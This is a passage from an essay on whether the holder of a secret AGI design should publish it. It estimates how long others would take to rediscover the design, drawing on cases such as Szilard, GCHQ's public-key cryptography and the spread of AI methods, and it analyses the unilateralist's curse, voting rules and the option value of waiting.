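The chance that each group will find the design matters as much as the number of groups. An originator who knows that fifty laboratories work in the area, but not how close they are, can't tell whether one of them will find it in ten weeks or twenty years.

An average can also mislead someone this uncertain. If the originator thinks the average wait for someone else to find the design is equally likely to be ten weeks or 20 years, the overall average is about ten years, but there is an even chance that someone will find it within about eight months.

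The formula assumes that the groups work independently and that their chances never change. In reality they read the same papers and buy the same chips, so their chances rise together. If fifty groups each have a 1% chance a year, and someone publishes a missing component that raises it to 10%, the expected wait immediately drops from two years to ten weeks.

It also assumes that whoever finds the design acts on it. Some people will drop the idea, fail to see its importance or keep quiet for the same reasons as the originator. If fifty groups each have a 10% chance a year of finding the design, and only one finder in twenty publishes or builds it, it would take about four years on average for someone to do so.

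Leaks shorten the wait before others have the design, especially when rediscovery is slow. Three confidants who each have a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year add about 15 percentage points to the yearly rate at which it gets out. If five groups are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding it in a given year, this cuts the average wait from 24 months to about 18. If each group's chance is only 1%, it cuts the wait from 20 years to five. Confiding in people is therefore riskier when the idea is obscure than when others are likely to find it soon.

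The originator's own success is evidence about how hard the design is to find. Suppose they initially thought it was equally likely to be easy to find, with each capable person having a 1% chance a year, or hard, with a 0.01% chance. Finding it in a given year is 100 times more likely if it is easy, so their success raises the probability that it is easy to about 99%. But if fifty equally capable people have looked for ten years without finding it, that probability falls to about 41%. If the necessary components have existed for only one year, the others' failure is much weaker evidence, and the probability falls only to about 98%.

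So it helps to know when the design first became possible. An idea that anyone could have had in 1995 has already survived a long search. One that depends on a technique published last spring has not, and other people who read the same paper may be halfway there. (The calculation also assumes the originator would have heard if one of the fifty had succeeded, which they might not if that person kept quiet too.)

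### Discoveries made more than once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each worked out how to make a telephone. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the components of an invention, someone will probably put them together, whoever is alive at the time.

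The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, most with two discoverers but two with nine. He thought many of the single discoveries would have been made again if a second researcher hadn't seen the result in print and stopped working on it.

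Neither list can show how often rediscovery happens, because both leave out discoveries that only one person made. Rediscovery would be common if the 264 multiples came from 1,000 discoveries of similar importance, but rare if they came from 100,000. The abandoned attempts Merton described would raise the true number of multiples, but nobody can count them either. The lists also depend on how alike two discoveries must be to count as the same one.

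Discoveries that someone made but never published are more useful to an originator, because they show how long others took to find the same thing. In the 1770s and early 1780s, the English scientist Henry Cavendish worked out two basic laws of electricity and left both in his notes. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published one about 12 years after Cavendish's experiment, and Georg Ohm published the other after about 46 years. Few people were studying electricity then, and they had no computers, so an AGI design is unlikely to stay hidden for 46 years. But one gap was nearly four times as long as the other, even though the same man had left both results unpublished in the same field.

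### Szilard and the chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, faced a decision much like the AGI originator's. In 1933 he began thinking about how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would multiply. He saw that this might power industry and also produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than any that existed.

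The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), used letters and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next. Szilard took out a patent, hoping to gain some control over the idea, and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. The Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936. He also proposed that physicists working in the dangerous area share their results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were cool towards him because they thought the reaction wouldn't work, suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and found secrecy in science alien.

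They were right about the reaction, since Szilard didn't know of an element that behaved as he needed and the mechanisms he was considering would have failed. Katja Grace studied the episode for MIRI as a possible model for dealing with AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, it is unclear whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither.

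Eventually Szilard lost faith in the idea too. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Five weeks later he cancelled the letter, because he had learned that scientists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus.

For more than five years, Szilard had been the only person concentrating on chain reactions. Then an experiment he had no part in led to the discovery of fission, which was the piece he was missing. Other physicists immediately saw that a chain reaction might be possible, and his lead shrank from years to weeks.

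Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on this question secret. Fermi said "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

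Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on fission. He said physicists in New York might decide on secrecy and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot. He thought every nuclear laboratory was probably studying fission, and he didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. After a long argument, Fermi accepted a majority decision to delay their papers, but when he heard of the French publication he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, which was the crucial figure. He and his friends began recruiting everyone else to a plan in which journals would receive papers as usual, so that authors could prove who was first, but delay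 printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

They came close to getting everyone to agree. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan despite doubting that anyone could keep such important results secret. Only the French still had to agree. Joliot believed in open science, and his team feared losing both the credit and the funding for nuclear power. They doubted that every laboratory would keep the agreement, especially since the request seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They had also read a mistaken news report suggesting that the Americans had already published the main result. On 7 April 1939 Joliot replied that he would publish.

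His team's next paper estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). After it appeared, scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research programmes. The paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

Fermi and the French both thought that scientists everywhere were racing to measure these neutrons. Weart found that only their two groups were doing that kind of experiment when the French made their first measurement. Overestimating the competition made secrecy look more hopeless than it was. Someone with an AGI design who assumes that "somebody at one of the big labs must be working on this" may be making the same mistake.

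In 1940 the physicists tried secrecy again, with better results. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could slow neutrons in a reactor without stopping the reaction. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep the result secret. Later that year German scientists measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen instead and never obtained enough of it.

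Soon afterwards Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. A few weeks later two physicists in California published the first step of the same process, because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then arranged for American journals to send him fission papers before printing them. He told the editors he expected to publish the papers eventually, with a note of their original dates.

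Weart lists which steps towards the bomb several groups found and which only one did. Three groups measured the neutrons from fission, and scientists in four countries worked out that a reactor was possible given a suitable material to slow the neutrons. By his account, the result about carbon, Turner's prediction and the first good estimate of how little uranium a bomb needed each came from a single group. Others may have reached these results in secret. Still, the discoveries seem to have differed greatly in how easily others could repeat them, even though they were in the same field and made within about a year of each other.

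According to MIRI's summary, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but the delay may not have mattered much because that project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Ord (2022), who drew lessons from the same history for people working on AI, warns against relying on a single case as a guide, since the bomb might have come about differently if history had run again. The episode is most safely used as evidence against sweeping claims. The carbon result, for example, counts against the claim that scientific secrecy can never work.

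### Public-key cryptography

Szilard was trying to organise strangers in several countries, whereas the British intelligence agency GCHQ had staff who were already bound to secrecy. They kept quiet for more than 20 years, but outsiders still made the same discovery.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Around the end of 1969, James Ellis of GCHQ realised that this wasn't necessary in principle. The recipient could publish one key for encoding messages and keep a different one secret for decoding. He didn't know of a mathematical function that would make this practical, and for over three years nobody else at GCHQ found one.

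In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found a method based on multiplying large prime numbers. The next year his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another, which let two people create a shared key over an open line. GCHQ kept all of this secret and doesn't seem to have made much use of it.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California and unaware of GCHQ's work, published the general idea in 1976 along with a method like Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had come up with a related scheme in 1974 for a course project that didn't interest his professor. GCHQ didn't reveal its work until 1997.

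Secrecy therefore kept Ellis's idea out of public use for six or seven years, Cocks's method for about four and Williamson's for about two. Once the general idea was in print, outsiders needed less than a year to find the method that had taken GCHQ more than three. Many more people were looking by then, and they knew what to look for. Similarly, if someone published only the general principle behind an AGI design, others could soon work out the rest.

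This history has the same weakness as the lists of multiple discoveries. People tell it because outsiders found the same methods and GCHQ later confirmed that it had found them first. If an agency made a discovery that nobody has repeated, that discovery is probably still secret.

### How quickly AI methods spread

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that had learned by trial and error to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published the results but not the details of the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. About ten weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a model that worked in a similar way. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper explaining the training. Within weeks academics had reproduced a simple version of the effect for about $30, though they were following published instructions.

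This was very fast, but DeepSeek had help. OpenAI had announced that trial-and-error training and longer reasoning both improved the results, so rivals knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Someone who keeps a design secret gives rivals neither kind of help. The episode is therefore better evidence of what happens after someone demonstrates a design than of how long others would take to find one that was kept secret.

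Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Developers can close this gap in ability by coming up with the leader's idea independently, copying it from a former employee, or finding a different idea that does the same job. An originator who counts only people with the same design in mind therefore overlooks rivals who could achieve the same results with a different one.

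If the design's main advantage is that it saves computing power, its owner can estimate how long that advantage would last. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three estimates of how quickly developers reduce the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard. In all three, the amount needed halves about every six to eight months. At seven months per halving, other developers would match a tenfold saving in about two years without seeing the design.

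MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests that followers move much faster than that. It found that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the computing power needed to catch up with an earlier model fell 16- to 60-fold each year. At that speed, others would match a tenfold saving in seven to ten months. A commenter objected that the result came mainly from two or three models whose developers had used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so anyone with better methods could easily match them with less. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly compares the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours, with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which had taken about 31 million on more powerful chips.

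Smooth yearly rates can hide the fact that a few ideas produced most of the progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify those ideas. An earlier estimate was that better methods had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. The team removed well-known improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much extra computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the computing power. Together, all the improvements the team tested or found in the literature could explain a gain of less than 100 times for small models.

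Much of the rest seems to have come from improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. By extrapolation, it would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale of leading models in 2017. The other important change was that developers corrected how they divided computing power between making a model bigger and giving it more text.

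Their reconstruction, extended to 2023, accounts for a 3,360-fold improvement. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the correction a factor of 3.7. Because these improvements multiply, their shares are best measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two together make up 88% of the total. These are long extrapolations, since the largest model the team trained had 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the transformer's share much lower, at about 20%, which is still a lot for one idea.

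If two ideas account for most of the progress, hiding one of them might have mattered a great deal, whereas hiding one of hundreds of small improvements would hardly matter. But an idea can be very important without being hard to find. The transformer relied on attention, a component that translation systems had used since 2014, and other researchers were also trying to get rid of the slow step-by-step processing of older networks. If its inventors had kept quiet, someone else would probably have built something similar within a few years.

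Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that an originator testing a design at home could underestimate it, because an improvement that grows with scale may look ordinary on one graphics card and turn out to be enormous in a data centre. A large developer that thought of the same design would quickly see its value. As computing power grows, more developers reach the scale at which such an idea stands out. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes this pattern as moderate evidence that efforts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless they also limit computing power. One person's silence limits only a single algorithm, so it will delay rediscovery less in a decade of rapidly growing data centres than it would if computing power stayed constant.

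### When AI systems look for ideas

All these histories are about human researchers, but in 2026 AI agents do part of the research. This should shorten the time until someone else finds the design, though it is hard to say by how much.

Agents can try many ideas quickly. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, they could make about 150 attempts at a single problem because each was quick to train and a program scored the result. This approach is well suited to improving existing training methods, so someone with an idea for such an improvement should expect others to find it soon. It is poorly suited to finding a completely new kind of AI, because the first versions may do nothing impressive for years and an agent that keeps whatever scores best would discard them.

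Running more agents doesn't help in proportion to their number, either. A thousand copies of the same model are likely to have similar ideas, so they may count as only a few independent groups in the waiting-time formula. Experiments also take time. If a project needs three months of thinking and nine months of training runs, instant thinking shortens it from twelve months to nine.

Agents may matter more because they increase the number of people who can search. Someone with a vague idea and no programming experience can now have an agent build a rough version over a weekend. The formula includes all of these people, even though most of them will find nothing.

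Whether others would find the design also depends on where it came from. If the central idea first appeared in a chatbot's answer, other people who ask similar questions may get a similar answer. Perhaps thousands of people would then have the same suggestion. Most of them would have ignored it, but only one needs to develop it. An idea that grew out of ten years in an unusual job is less likely to occur to other people, with or without a chatbot.

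### A cheap approach that few people pursue

The evidence so far suggests that others would find a design resembling existing AI within months or a few years. But Steven Byrnes, who gave the example of the virus and the CDC, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never become AGI, and that someone will sooner or later find a very different approach that works more like the human brain.

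He points to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as evidence that such an approach exists. He thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the human genome, so the algorithm can't be very complicated. Yet the same brain design has let people learn to farm, do physics and run companies, none of which it evolved to do. Scientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that comes close to matching it.

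Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI could learn everything from scratch on a single gaming graphics card, using less than a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using to train language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could then build one, if they knew how. He also thinks that once the approach does anything that looks relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work, and no more than about two calendar years.

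Byrnes argues that a powerful and cheap AGI design could exist without anyone having found it yet. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly when people could have invented them many years earlier, but he gives wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction as examples. He also points out that mathematicians haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame, and that its proof might still turn out to be fairly simple.

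The suitcase example is weak support because nobody was spending billions of dollars on better suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis is a closer comparison, since many brilliant people have tried to prove it, but nobody knows whether a simple proof exists. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complained that the argument's controversial parts rest on Byrnes's intuition. That criticism seems fair for his hardware estimate, which depends on what he thinks the brain is computing. Language models have also taken over a good deal of AI research since he wrote, which makes his first claim harder to believe. But even if language models do reach AGI, there may still be a cheaper approach that nobody has found.

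If Byrnes is right, someone with a working design of this kind has a much more valuable secret than someone with a clever improvement to language models, because few people are looking in the right place and decades of failure suggest that each has a small chance of success. He estimated that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away. On that estimate, publishing a working design now would bring AGI forward by years and give it to tens of thousands of people whom no government could easily monitor.

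The secret would also be fragile. Byrnes thinks progress towards this kind of AGI comes mainly from researchers who experiment with small models and post their results online. Any of them might publish a missing component, as Hahn and Strassmann did for Szilard when they reported fission. The wait could then fall from decades to months with little warning, because he expects the approach to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished.

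Byrnes also doesn't think secrecy solves the problem. He can imagine a group with a long lead and excellent secrecy going slowly enough to test its system properly, but he expects this to gain months at best. Secrecy also keeps most safety researchers from working on the design. He proposes studying the brain now and preparing for brain-like AGI before anyone builds it. Someone whose design is related to published work could do something similar by helping with the safety of the published version and keeping the improvement secret.

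### Estimating the wait for a particular design

An originator doesn't have to decide whether Byrnes is right about AI in general. They need to know which situation their own design resembles:

| Feature of the design | Suggests a wait of months | Suggests a wait of years |
|---|---|---|
| When its components became available | In the past year or two | Decades ago |
| Who has the necessary knowledge | Most AI engineers | People who combine two distant fields |
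| How early versions perform | Better than existing methods on standard tests | Worse than existing methods for a long time |
| Where the idea came from | A recent paper or a chatbot | Long experience that few people share |
| What would replace it | Several other methods | Nothing known |

A design with mostly short-wait features probably isn't worth keeping quiet for years. Its originator may have only a few months to tell a safety researcher something the field doesn't already know, so waiting until the design is perfect would waste most of that lead. For a design with mostly long-wait features, silence may provide as much time as people calling for delay in 2026 wanted, and each additional person told puts more of that time at risk.

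A design looks likely to stay secret for decades if only one person believes in it, it draws on fields nobody else combines, and it performs badly in early tests. But these are also signs that the design doesn't work. Szilard's patent had all these features in 1936, and his critics were right at the time that it didn't work.

The estimate also needs revising as other people publish. A similar paper may leave out parts a rival would still need, even if the originator is tempted to conclude that there is nothing left to hide. Fermi concluded this in March 1939. Szilard asked which part was still missing from the published work, and the following year the missing part included the result about carbon. An originator can prepare by listing, while nobody else seems close, the components a rival would need and which of them are already public. The secret is nearly worthless once a new paper supplies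 the last missing component, but if the paper supplies only one of five, most of the time before a rival finds the design may still remain.

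## Whose judgement should decide?

In April 1939 nearly every physicist Szilard had approached was willing to delay publishing on fission. Joliot wasn't, and he published his paper. Secrecy needed everyone's cooperation, so one laboratory could end it. If several people hold the same AGI design, whoever most favours publishing it can likewise decide for all of them.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the problem that arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. They may all want what is best for the world, and their estimates of the action's value may be accurate on average, but the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them badly overestimates its value.

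The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder has the most optimistic estimate of the item's worth, and so has probably paid too much.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. He thought they would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but one was enough to give the country one of its worst pests.

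### The calculation

Let *V* be the true value of publishing a design, which is negative if publishing does more harm than good. Each of *N* holders estimates *V* with a random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*, the chance that a given holder publishes is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of them does is

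1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A holder publishes only if they overestimate the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. Five independent holders all stay silent with probability 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so there is a 58% chance that somebody publishes.

| True value of publishing | 1 holder | 5 holders | 20 holders |
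|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

The table measures harm in units of the typical error, so the bottom row applies to a very dangerous design only if people's errors about it are small enough for everybody to see the danger. Informed people disagree about whether AGI would cure most diseases or kill everyone, so their errors about an AGI design may be as large as the stakes. If a design is three times as harmful as one in the row for −1, but the errors are also three times as large, the chances are still those in the row for −1.

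The holders' errors may also be correlated. If all five learned about AI from the same few writers, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and the chance that somebody publishes falls from 58% towards 16%.

The same calculation applies to building the design. If building it has a true value of −1 and five groups could do it, there is a 58% chance that at least one decides to build it. Fewer people can build an AGI than can post a document, and a funder or an engineer may refuse to help, so *N* is probably smaller. But in the model, the value of an act doesn't depend on who does it. This is roughly true of publishing, whereas each group that considers building tends to think the result would be safer in its own hands. If that belief raises every group's estimate by half a unit, each group's chance of building rises to 31%, and the chance that at least one builds rises to 84%.

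### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. The change should be large enough that, if everyone made it, the group would no longer be biased towards acting. They discuss several ways to do this.

The holders can share their evidence and deliberate together, but with an AGI design, sharing the evidence may mean sharing the design. Each person the originator consults also becomes a holder, so telling four people moves the originator from the first column of the table to the second. The group should agree on how to decide before anyone explains the design.

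If they still disagree after talking, they can **vote**. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that someone who loses the vote can go on believing that the others are wrong. Here is how different rules would work for five holders under the same assumptions:

| Rule | Publish a design worth −1 | Withhold a design worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | 0.01% |
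| One person, chosen arbitrarily, decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Publish if the average estimate is positive | 1% | 1% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Letting one arbitrary person decide removes the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the tallest person, though they doubt people would adopt the rule. A majority vote does much better because this rule ignores the other four people's judgement.

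It isn't obvious who should have a vote. Someone who worked out half of the design and dropped it because it looked dangerous is no longer a holder, so a vote among holders over-represents people who liked the idea. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, and excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result. An originator could at least include one or two people who know the subject and would never have worked on such a design.

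Holders can also **defer to an institution**, or create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines. Those scientists were able to meet, but private holders of an AGI design have no such conference or official body to turn to.

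Holders who can't communicate can each **raise their own threshold**, and publish only if their estimate is above some number *T* instead of above zero. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, give a formula for the best threshold. It is the *T* that maximises

∫ *V* *P*(*V*) [1 − *F*(*T* − *V*)ᴺ] d*V*.

The expected value of using a given threshold is the sum of each possible value of publishing multiplied by its probability and by the chance that at least one holder's estimate is above the threshold. If the possible values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two holders and 1 for four.

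With a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of four holders publishes a design worth −1 falls from 50% to about 9%. A design worth +1 is still published 94% of the time. This is a large gain in safety for a small loss, and the holders don't need to communicate with each other.

### Holders the originator can't see

To choose a threshold, an originator needs some idea of how many other people have the design. They usually don't know whether anyone else has it, let alone what those people decided. If nobody has published the design, either nobody else has it or everyone who has it chose to keep quiet.

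When nobody has published a design, that is much stronger evidence of harm if the originator knows others had it and chose not to publish. Suppose publishing is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and the originator's own estimate is positive. If nobody else has the design, the chance that publishing is harmful is 16%. If the originator learns that four other people had it, judged it independently and all held back, the chance is 99%, because at least one of them would almost certainly have published a good design. If the originator knows only that nobody has published, and had thought it equally likely that four others had the design or that none did, the chance is 22%.

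An originator may not know whether anyone else has had the same idea, so others' silence should make the originator only slightly more cautious about publishing. People who have had the idea may be silent for ordinary reasons, such as not noticing that it was important. Their silence is strong evidence against publishing only if they considered publishing and decided against it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was in this position in 1939. He noticed that fission released extra neutrons and might make an immensely powerful bomb possible. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with unilaterally triggering Britain's bomb project, though British scientists had also written to their government after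 Joliot's paper. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use a bomb offensively.

Someone who can't hold a real vote can imagine one, and publish only if they think most people capable of publishing the design would approve. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so this is less reliable than voting. But someone who expects most informed people to object is probably unusually optimistic about publishing.

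### Would sensible people already allow for this?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* accepts the calculation but points out that it applies to people who act on their own impressions without considering what the others' silence means. Rational people with shared aims would partly correct for the curse even if they couldn't talk to each other.

Suppose publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, wrongly publishing and wrongly staying silent are equally harmful, and each of five people who hold the design has an independent impression that is right 75% of the time. The choice of a holder with a favourable impression matters only if nobody else publishes. If the other four act on their own impressions and none publishes, all four impressions must be unfavourable. With four unfavourable impressions and one favourable, the chance that publishing is good is only 1 in 28, so this holder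 should stay silent.

But if everyone reasons like this, nobody publishes, whether their impression is favourable or not, so the others' silence gives no information. Each holder should then go back to trusting their own impression. The reasoning is consistent only if each holder with a favourable impression publishes with some probability between zero and one. In this example, that probability is 43% with five holders and 15% with fifteen.

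| How the holders decide | Publish when harmful: 5 holders | 15 holders | Withhold when useful: 5 holders | 15 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 76% | 99% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 43% | 14% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

For rational holders, then, harmful publication doesn't become almost certain as the group grows. But they still publish a harmful design 43% of the time, and voting is much safer. The result also depends on how sure people want to be before they publish. A holder who insisted on 90% confidence wouldn't act on an impression that is right only 75% of the time, even if nobody else had the design.

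The argument comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which is about juries. If a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote guilty. A juror with private doubts may therefore infer that the others saw something convincing, and vote guilty too. The paper shows that requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

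People do reason this way to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules (2000)*, volunteers in groups of three or six made jury-like decisions. Under a unanimity rule, many voted for the equivalent of guilty even though their private information suggested innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less well.

These volunteers had an easier problem than an originator does. The reply to Bostrom and colleagues assumes that each holder knows how many others there are and how reliable their impressions are. It also assumes that everyone starts with the same odds, forms an impression independently and wants the same outcome. A holder who mainly wants fame will publish even if the others' silence suggests they shouldn't. If a company keeps the design quiet because it hopes to profit, its silence is no evidence that publishing would be harmful.

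An originator who suspects that the other holders haven't thought about this should be more cautious than the table suggests. If the design is worth publishing and the others follow their own impressions, one of them will very probably publish it. So the originator adds little by publishing a good design, and may be the only one who would publish a bad one.

### When one person can block everyone

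If everyone must agree before a design is published, the most pessimistic person decides instead. The last row of the table of voting rules, which is the reverse of the first, shows that five people who need unanimity will almost never publish a harmful design but will withhold a useful one 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

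By default, anyone who knows an AGI design can disclose it, and nobody has a veto. Groups create vetoes when they commit to secrecy, as Conjecture did when it required unanimous agreement before telling other groups about a secret project. The rule protects the design, but it can also stop the group from telling governments that dangerous AI may need less computing power than they think, or telling safety researchers about a flaw in a method they rely on.

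A group can avoid this by using different rules for different disclosures. It might require four votes out of five to publish the design and three to send a warning that leaves out the mechanism. On the numbers above, the four-vote rule beats a simple majority if wrongly publishing is more than about five times as bad as wrongly withholding. That is plausible if the group can vote again later, because a wrong refusal then only delays publication. A member who objects when the other four approve should also consider that their own judgement may be the one that is unusually far off.

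### People who were right to act alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the whole principle of conformity. People have often done great good by defying the majority. Harriet Tubman led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis urged doctors to wash their hands. Conformity, fear of punishment and the difficulty of having a new idea already discourage people from acting alone, and the principle would discourage them further. Anyone who wants a person to hold back should have to point to a specific harm.

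Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone more easily than the failures. They add that the curse could be real even if acting alone has done good on balance, because earlier societies were so deferential that some extra defiance helped. They also suggest that a wider vote might have supported some of the dissenters. Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, but many outsiders might have voted for it.

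Stanislav Petrov, another of the objection's examples, fits silence better than publication, because he acted alone by withholding something dangerous. In 1983, as a Soviet officer, he judged that a warning of American missiles was false and didn't report it as an attack.

Armstrong's response better explains when the curse matters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even though many others are screening drugs too, because later trials are meant to catch dangerous ones. Society often has safeguards like this against one person's bad judgement. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where they are missing, as with small risks of enormous harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. In 2016 he gave future AI as an example of all three.

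Governments have regulated AI more since then, but a published AGI design still doesn't have to pass any equivalent of a drug trial before people can run it. The demand for a specific harm is also easy to meet, because a working AGI design might help a careless builder kill everyone, whereas Semmelweis's critics risked at most some lost time by washing their hands.

### If nobody else has the design

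The curse disappears when only one person has the design. That person may still be wrong, but they aren't the most optimistic member of a group, so they have no reason to raise their threshold for publishing on that account. They also can't rely on anyone else to publish a useful idea if they wrongly keep it secret. Being more cautious to allow for other holders who don't exist would lead them to withhold good ideas without any benefit.

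Few people can be sure, though, that they are the only one who has found the design, and others may find it later. Each later finder will face the same decision and make their own errors in judging it, so someone who stays silent today prevents only their own mistake.

### What waiting preserves

An originator who can't tell how many other people have the design has another reason for caution. Publication can't be undone, while someone who stays quiet can still publish later. This reason applies even if no one else has the design.

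In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) compare such a choice to dyeing a white cloth black, which is much easier to do than to undo. They define a decision's reversibility as the inverse of the cost of going back, and that cost is effectively infinite for a published AGI design.

Being able to reverse a decision is valuable only to someone who is uncertain and can learn more. Suppose publishing today has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm, so it is worth 2 units on average. Waiting a year would reduce the possible good to 9 units and leave the possible harm unchanged. If the originator learns during that year whether publishing would do good or harm, and publishes only if it would do good, the average rises to 5.4 units. If they learn nothing and publish anyway, it falls to 1.4.

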